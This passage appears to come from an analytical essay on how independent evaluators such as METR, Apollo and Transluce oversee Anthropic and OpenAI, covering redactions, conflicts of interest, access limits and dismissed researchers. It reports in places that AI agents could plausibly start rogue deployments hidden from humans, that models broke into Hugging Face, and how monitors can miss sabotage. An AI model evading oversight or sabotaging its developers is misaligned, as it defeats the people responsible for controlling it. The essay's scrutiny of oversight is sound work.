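| Pay and promotion | From the New York Fed | From the NRC | Usually from an organisation that needs further agreements |
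| Power over the company | The Federal Reserve can fine or restrict a bank | The NRC can fine or close a plant | None beyond criticism or withdrawal |
| Publication | Findings on individual banks mostly confidential | Most safety reports public | Depends on the agreement |

The New York Fed's examiners had a legal right to enter the banks they inspected, an outside employer with its own career ladder, and the Federal Reserve's power to punish banks. By Beim's account, they still deferred to the banks. This was partly because the law gave them access to records but couldn't make bankers volunteer information that wasn't in them. Examiners who valued that information risked losing it if they challenged a bank, much as an AI evaluator who criticizes a company risks not being invited back.

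Having a separate employer also gave examiners only limited protection. Their promotions depended on managers at the New York Fed rather than on Goldman, but those managers had their own reasons to want consensus and good relations with the banks. Member banks elect six of the New York Fed's nine directors, although the directors don't supervise individual banks. An inspector's employer can also come under political pressure. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Hanson from the NRC, and Hanson said the dismissal was without cause.

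The inspectors on site also lacked the power to punish. Segarra could write a finding, but it could not become the New York Fed's official view unless her superiors agreed. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff drafted a shutdown order that senior officials chose not to issue. A government evaluator at an AI company could likewise have full access but report to a manager who prefers not to use the findings.

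Legal powers still help, because a plant can't cancel a resident inspector's access over a report it dislikes. But inspectors also need a way to report an unwelcome finding when their own manager is reluctant, such as a written record of dissent that the manager can't edit, or a right to take the finding to an inspector general. An AI evaluator invited in by a company may have one advantage if its agreement lets it publish without the company's approval. The public could then read a finding that a New York Fed examiner would have had to keep confidential.

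## METR's reviews of Anthropic and other AI companies

METR can examine an AI company only with the company's agreement. When it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, it could not tell the public anything without permission. It now publishes its own conclusions, but companies usually keep a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's public report. In response, METR publishes a redaction statement on whether the company removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

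### From confidential pilots to published reviews

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. It took its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. After the team tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, some people took it for an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, published in 2024, says the tests were informal pilots of what an audit might involve, not audits. Confidentiality agreements covered all of the work, so METR was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would influence a release. The team's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI, the team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the final version, which was more capable in some relevant ways.

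Some later agreements let METR publish an evaluation only after the company had reviewed and approved it, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Under such terms, an evaluator can still publish criticism of a company, but only criticism the company accepts.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports worked differently. In a risk report, a company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and gives its evidence, and METR checked the argument. The first review was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR read drafts with and without the redactions, so it could judge whether Anthropic had removed anything important. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

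In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent one version in February and a revised one on 3 March, and METR (2026) published a review of each. Publishing both is useful because readers can see what the evaluator first objected to. If an evaluator comments privately on a weak draft and the company then fixes it, the public sees only a sound report and a friendly review.

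METR did the same in May, but its review was much more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the survey's sample too small and its answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

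METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. It advised readers to use the original review, in which it judged the report as Anthropic had first written it, whereas an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would probably have recommended the updated one.

The same review showed a limit of redaction statements. The February report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But it relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic summarised or left out, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. A company doesn't need to redact evidence it never put in the draft, so a redaction statement can be accurate even when readers lack most of what they need.

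### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined whether the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

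METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make one that would survive a serious attempt to stop it. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but told them it was giving notice, not asking for permission.

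Each company could also withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not tell the public. Readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. If one left because its monitoring looked bad, the report would make the industry look safer than it was, even though every sentence in it was true. The right to withdraw also gave METR a reason to be careful with the companies that stayed, since losing one of the four would have badly damaged the project.

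Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information. METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

METR was unusually open about how it had held back. It wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected the project's design and smaller decisions, such as how often it contested a redaction. It also left out some unflattering claims, which it described as "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

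METR still stood by its conclusions, saying that the claims it dropped were not central and that no redaction it had left unmentioned was important to the conclusions. That is a reasonable defence of the main finding, which was uncomfortable for the companies. It is less reassuring about everything else, because only METR and the companies know what METR left out. One reader of the summary said that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. If so, Pfeffer and Salancik's theory would predict that METR makes most of the concessions, and the silent exit was a large concession.

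The new terms did not apply to all of METR's later work. In September 2026, METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had 10 working days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) disclosed all this at the top of the page, but readers still can't tell which words Anthropic changed.

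### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging the industry to slow down. He proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators, "such as METR", ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whatever other companies did.

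METR published its own principles on 14 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that, under these principles, METR keeps the right to disclose whether a company has redacted material and whether any finding depends significantly on what is missing. This was stricter than the practice in the *Frontier Risk Report*, where a company could remove details without readers knowing.

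The next day, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace, and that it could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), their access was close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

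In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see that material and give the public "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Anthropic said evaluators need expertise and independence, and that an independent evaluator should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally.

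METR meets the first part of that definition more clearly than the last. A team that works at Anthropic's desks, on its computers and with its permission is operationally dependent on it in the ordinary sense. Some of this is for security. METR disclosed in August that it had had two security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Using Anthropic's computers lowers the risk of a breach, but it also means Anthropic can stop the work by taking them back.

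### How fast Anthropic's research was accelerating

METR's most detailed work at Anthropic ran from 12 August, two months before that announcement, to 29 October. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. If each model helps to build a better one, AI could improve too quickly for the people responsible for checking it to keep up.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its review of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed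 that person's work.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and on what employees told it.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The clearest published evidence was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. If a company's best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, its progress is 1.9 times as fast.

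| Measure | Estimated speed-up | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times | The 95% range, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only error in the models' scores |
| Benchmark index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of these fit the data about equally well |
| Benchmark index, with all developers' models | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks than others |
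| Employees' own speed, from votes on Slack | 12 times | Describes personal productivity, and METR treated it as very loose evidence |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

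The published index is consistent with almost no change, since some reasonable assumptions put the speed-up at only 1.1 times. METR's greater confidence came partly from evidence that the public can't see. In its redaction statement, METR wrote that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of how much training methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

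METR quoted Anthropic's explanation for the redactions, which was that the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The reason is plausible. A rival that learned which changes to training had worked best could copy them, and that would particularly worry a company whose chief executive wanted the industry to slow down. But Anthropic would also have ordinary commercial reasons to keep such information secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it redacted only what it had to. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

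Anthropic also narrowed the investigation midway by dropping METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding. But the public still has no outside estimate of the split, which bears directly on how seriously Anthropic takes safety.

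Some coverage, including Bot Mutiny's and Brinsa's, mentioned the redactions in the headline. But the one-sentence summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave only the result, which it attributed to "an independent monitoring group". Readers who stopped there would not know that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

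### The August report and the November filing

METR published a second document the same day that is better evidence that deep access can produce an unwelcome finding. Anthropic had issued a public risk report on its models in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it.

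METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

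The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but someone who hears "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.4, and would not guess that the company thought it might already have passed 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

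METR's November estimate doesn't prove Anthropic's August statement wrong, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast the work would have gone without AI. METR compared the company's recent progress with its earlier progress, whatever the cause. If the rate of progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR's stronger point is that the public version left out a doubt that Anthropic had written down in the private one, which nobody without access to both could have noticed. The public had only that version for about twelve weeks.

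On 10 November, five days after METR's two publications, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The announcement was in an amended S-1, a document that companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The policy applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

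The dates don't establish that METR forced the announcement. Anthropic's staff had seen the same internal data as METR, and a company preparing to sell shares has its own legal reasons to disclose risks. Anthropic also gave a different basis from METR, which thought that models already in use in July had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not concede this in the filing. METR's work may have influenced the decision or its timing, or Anthropic may have been about to make the announcement anyway.

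### Gyges's objections

About a week after Amodei's essay, and before METR's team had its new access, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) asked *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered "No."

Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that under the independence standards for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from judging Anthropic. Gyges also argues that free tokens are worth money, and that some of METR's funding can be traced to investors in Anthropic.

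METR deserves credit for being open about its ties, as Gyges agrees, but disclosing a tie does not remove it. The usual defence is that the field is small, and Anthropic's announcement listed expertise in testing frontier models among its requirements for an evaluator. That explains why a company might choose METR, but it doesn't make METR look independent to anyone who would reject the same explanation from a bank's auditor. The May and November reviews are some evidence that METR is independent in fact. In them, people with friends at Anthropic published findings that the company's survey was poorly designed and that its public wording was less informative than its private estimate.

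The second objection is that METR has too few people. It had told the press that it had about 35 employees, and Gyges thought only a small fraction of them worked directly on evaluating models, whereas Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR can since afford to grow, as it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The November assessment also shows that two or three people can investigate one well-chosen question in eleven weeks. But Amodei's proposal was much broader. Six people could hardly check a company's safety commitments, training methods and incidents at once, and would have to rely heavily on employees to tell them where to look. They would also have no equivalent of the regional office that the two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant can call on.

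Finally, Gyges objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision. METR's staff know that the company could ask them to leave. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could instead have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

Amodei made his commitment in public, and Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Removing METR after a harsh report would be embarrassing, but it would not necessarily break the pledge, because Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to others. Having several evaluators gives the public more than one opinion, but it also makes each evaluator easier to replace. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access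 to companies, as Bot Mutiny reports.

Gyges is therefore right that METR can't check Anthropic the way a government regulator checks a bank. But concluding that METR is no meaningful check goes too far, since things other than a regulator's powers can constrain a company. METR's access led to a correction that Anthropic had not made on its own. The example is modest, because the correction concerned the wording used to describe a number, and Anthropic didn't have to respond.

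### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Auditors need precise claims and agreed standards, and AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control are too vague to prove or disprove. She thought outside investigators should instead earn trust by working more like scientists, collecting new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

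Companies could then learn from one another's methods, which is hard to do in private because they are competitors. Scientists with nothing to gain from faster development could join the debate about standards. Publication would also let outsiders check the evaluators' work. Nobody can tell from a verdict alone whether an investigation was any good, but a weak or overly friendly investigation is much easier to spot when the evaluator publishes its evidence and methods. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they would no longer have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

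This partly answers Gyges, because a reader who can check the evidence has less reason to care who the evaluator's friends are. Cotra accepted that redactions would make complete openness impossible, and gave METR's August investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as an example that came fairly close. METR published its methods for that investigation, but not its prompts or code.

The November assessment fell well short of her standard. Readers could check the benchmark analysis but not most of what METR found more informative, so they had to rely on its judgement and reputation, which is where its ties to the company matter. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator, with different friends and funders, read the unredacted evidence and publish a short opinion on whether it supports the conclusion. This would reveal Anthropic's secrets to a few more people, but not to its competitors.

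### METR's record against the four signs

There is little evidence that a company has made METR change a finding. In March and May 2026 METR published its reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's reports, so outsiders could look for unexplained changes between them. They can't do the same for the Mythos 5.1 summary, which Anthropic had the chance to edit.

METR disclosed that some findings were withheld. Anthropic's redactions in November are the largest case, but METR's own omissions in the *Frontier Risk Report* are in one way more troubling, because a redaction statement doesn't cover them. A careful evaluator should drop claims it can't defend, but METR did not state whether it dropped weak claims that favoured the companies as well as those that didn't. If it dropped only the unfavourable ones, everything in the report could still be accurate, but the companies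 would look better than the evidence warranted.

METR's demands don't appear to have softened as its access grew. In 2024 it wanted outside evaluators to have formal arrangements with companies, and by May 2026 it wanted regular assessments across the industry and clearer standards for what companies disclose. Its president gave written testimony to the Senate in September on how to anticipate incidents involving AI agents. METR's reviews of Anthropic also became more critical between October 2025 and November 2026. In the October, May and November reviews, it still accepted the company's conclusion that risk was low. This is most likely because the risk from those particular models was low, but we can't tell from these reviews how METR would handle a disagreement over the main conclusion.

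The questions METR did not pursue are harder to judge. It did not ask to test Anthropic's unreleased models in the autumn, perhaps because it thought it would learn more about the speed of research from records and interviews. Anthropic, not METR, dropped the check on computing power. The clearest case is METR's decision to discourage comparisons between the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report*. This is defensible because the companies gave different information and a crude ranking could mislead. But a customer or a legislator might well want to know which company was worst at monitoring its own AI agents, and METR had already written a private report on each company.

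## OpenAI's embedded assessors and its dismissal of three researchers

Interviews like METR's at Anthropic are possible only if employees are willing to talk and their employer lets them. Both conditions came into question at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of information and then admitted four outside evaluators on terms that restricted, among other things, whom they could talk to.

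### The dismissals

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI replied the next day that they had committed a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The company said it had investigated before dismissing them and had not done so because they raised safety concerns.

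In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a separate explanation for each person. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They wrote that the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along, and Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni had been working with people outside the company on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that humans can check it for signs of misbehaviour. He said he had discussed this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

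Wang said she had permission to use an executive's inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three researchers also denied leaking a story to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

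Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, or that Korbak and Balesni dealt closely with outsiders as part of their work. The dispute is over whether the researchers broke the company's rules, and perhaps over what the rules were. To settle it, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policies in force when each was sent. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee in a fast-moving investigation can break a new rule by following earlier practice. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in deciding which of its secrets employees share with outsiders, including safety groups.

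More broadly, the researchers complained that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denied that it punished anyone for raising concerns, but a dismissal can frighten people whatever the reason for it. An engineer who believes that Korbak was doing his job, and can't tell what he did wrong, is safest telling METR less than Korbak did. The letter asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if the company was right to dismiss all three.

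It is hard to know how large this chilling effect is. The letter does not identify anyone who stopped talking, and the dismissed researchers who wrote it have a stake in how people see their dismissal. But people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so publicly. METR may be in the best position to judge, since it dealt with OpenAI's staff during the summer investigation and has now agreed to work with them again. It would also be informative to see whether employees still sign public statements. According to the letter, 394 of them had signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development.

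*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), by an author who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, cites the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is risky. Whistleblower laws may do little to protect employees who only talk to an evaluator. An engineer who tells an evaluator that a safety test was badly designed is usually not reporting a legal violation, and could have as little protection as Carmen Segarra did at the New York Fed.

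### From Altman's pledge to four pilots

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators less access. On 12 September the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators what he called "employee-like access", with desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*. Anthropic had announced a similar plan shortly before.

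Ten days later, OpenAI was less specific. It said outside groups could assess its models during training, and that it might bring them into its offices for the most sensitive work. It was talking to METR and to Redwood Research, another safety group, but did not name a partner or set terms. The dismissals became public more than a week after that, so they can't easily explain the vaguer description.

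OpenAI kept working with METR. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. These "embedded assessors", as OpenAI calls them, are broadly meant to find out whether its models work against their developers' intentions and whether its tests and safeguards would reveal this.

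The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) quoted the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evaluators have also published their own accounts, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their overseers | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and some employees | Asks for market rates as a general policy | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
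| Goodfire | Its researchers monitor and debug training runs | The internal activity of models, which it analyses with its own software | Looks like contract work, in Mowshowitz's view | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in one large training run, and may then test OpenAI's monitoring | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of what they did | Refuses company money as a general policy | METR's general principles reserve the right to disclose redactions |
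| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety arguments | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs | Its own report, but with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's agreement appears to give it the most freedom within a narrow area. The agreement covers OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its methods as it learns more, so it can follow unexpected leads unless they lead to another model.

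Unlike the other three assessors, Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer. That may well do more immediate good than a public report, but it is closer to consulting than to outside review. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, has invested in Goodfire. Neither fact shows that Goodfire's work is biased, but a reader who wants an independent opinion of OpenAI should probably give more weight to the other three.

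Apollo Research, unlike METR, is willing to charge the companies it evaluates. Its published norms bar staff with a financial interest in an organisation from taking part in that organisation's evaluation. The Gujarat experiment gives reason to worry when the party under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. But OpenAI also chose METR and Transluce, and they still depend on OpenAI even though they refuse a fee. Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices, workspace and computing power. OpenAI must also approve each of them beforehand, and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are sensible grounds, but outsiders would struggle to tell a real security objection from an objection to a particular critic.

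Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had picked four good partners and deserved credit for acting voluntarily. He also wrote that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its White House Accord promises, which Mowshowitz found plausible, but it did not mention the stronger pledge of 12 September. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

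OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, its frontier assurances lead, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. Starting small is a reasonable way to test whether a company can admit outsiders without leaking secrets. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Until they do, Transluce will be writing its first report on OpenAI while the company decides how much access to give it for the second.

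### What the public and the board will see

Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if this meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a larger restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but if it found early signs of something like the Hugging Face break-in there, it could not publish them under the agreement.

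Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, either directly or if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. Many New York Fed examiners had no comparable way to bypass a manager who preferred a milder finding.

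This is valuable, because executives can't keep a bad result from the committee by calling it confidential. But the committee is part of the organisation that the evaluators are judging. If it received a serious finding about an unreleased model and did nothing, the public might never learn about the finding. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the same committee, among others, so it is now responsible for both the evaluators' complaints and the question of how freely employees may talk to the evaluators.

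### Apollo's right to describe its own limits

In September, before the pilots began, Apollo Research set out principles for embedded evaluations. It proposed that an evaluator try to verify or refute each of a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This would give the evaluation a clear question. For example, an evaluator can test a company's claim that its monitors would detect a model sabotaging its work, but not a general claim that the company takes safety seriously.

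In its case for embedded evaluators, Apollo Research also argued for access equivalent to an employee's, partly because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself. A test of the finished model can't show whether monitoring covers every place the model is used, or what managers do when an alarm goes off.

Apollo said before the work began that the OpenAI pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo agreed to take part anyway and called its announcement *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If the six staff all work full time for the four months, they will put in nearly four times as much labour as METR spent on its November assessment of Anthropic.

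Apollo considered it essential that OpenAI let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" rights. Each of Apollo's two reports will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.

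The permitted and forbidden reasons for a redaction will often overlap. Suppose Apollo found that a monitor missed a third of the harmful actions in a test. The design of the monitor, the test and the exact figure might all be confidential. If OpenAI redacted them, Apollo might be able to report only that the monitoring had weaknesses, which is true of every monitor. OpenAI would not have removed anything because it was unfavourable, but the finding would have lost most of its force. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions matters most in a case like this, because Apollo could say that the missing evidence was much stronger than the published sentence suggests.

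Transluce has a similar right and plans to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from which companies could withdraw silently. However, these disclosures still won't reveal requests that an evaluator decided not to make because it expected a refusal.

### Employees as sources

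Apollo's terms are strictest about conversations. OpenAI has approved a list of employees the team may talk to. If someone not on the list approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported.

Suppose the monitoring records that OpenAI provides show no serious incidents in the spring, but an engineer who is not on the list knows that the monitor was switched off for two weeks in April. The records don't show this, because a monitor that is off produces no alarms. The engineer sees an Apollo evaluator in the canteen and starts to explain. Under the rule, the evaluator has to stop the conversation and contact OpenAI, which will then probably learn who wanted to talk and can guess why.

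An engineer who remembers the October dismissals might decide not to bother. Apollo would then write its report without knowing about April. OpenAI wouldn't have had to refuse anything or threaten anyone, so Apollo would have no refusal to report.

Even if the conversation goes ahead, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A good argument for this rule is that employees may misremember or know only part of the story, so a statement the company has confirmed is better evidence than a casual remark. Confirming a statement also puts the company on record, so it would be embarrassed if the statement proved false. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

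But OpenAI then decides which of its employees' statements become evidence. If it declines to attest to one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, though it probably couldn't reveal what the employee had said. Readers would know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not whether it was a trivial detail or a two-week gap in monitoring.

Apollo could instead use the remark as a lead and look for its own proof, such as a log showing when the monitor was running. This would work well for an evaluator with broad access, but for one with narrow access, the log may be outside the agreed scope, and the evaluator would have to ask OpenAI for it. The restrictions on conversations and on access therefore make each other worse, because an evaluator under both needs documents to support what it can't quote people saying, but relies on people to tell it which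 documents to request.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would show what staff say to one another when they are not preparing answers for evaluators. They would also contain commercial plans and personal matters, so OpenAI has a reason to keep outsiders from reading all of them. It could perhaps let evaluators search only the channels where staff discuss the models under review.

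Resident inspectors at nuclear plants work under nearly the opposite arrangement, with a legal right to the same access as regular employees. An AI company could adopt a modest version without a law. It could promise that any employee may talk privately to an embedded evaluator about safety, keep its right to remove secrets from the final report, and state in writing that it will not punish anyone for doing so. Once the evaluators have signed confidentiality agreements, this would protect the information about as well as the present rule does. It would also answer the dismissed researchers' complaint that nobody knows what is allowed.

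### The December dispute over scope

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilots, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted Apollo's whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had earlier said that, for the first stage, it would provide "selected" models and saved versions, along with training data, monitoring systems and researchers who could explain them. The word "selected" left plenty of room for disagreement because it could mean even a single model.

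Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said Meinke's statement mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking. His reference to initial access suggests that OpenAI may yet widen it.

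Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo, it wrote that OpenAI was offering less access than its announcement had promised, which had already fallen short of Altman's pledge. Nightingale judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine, and its researchers said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

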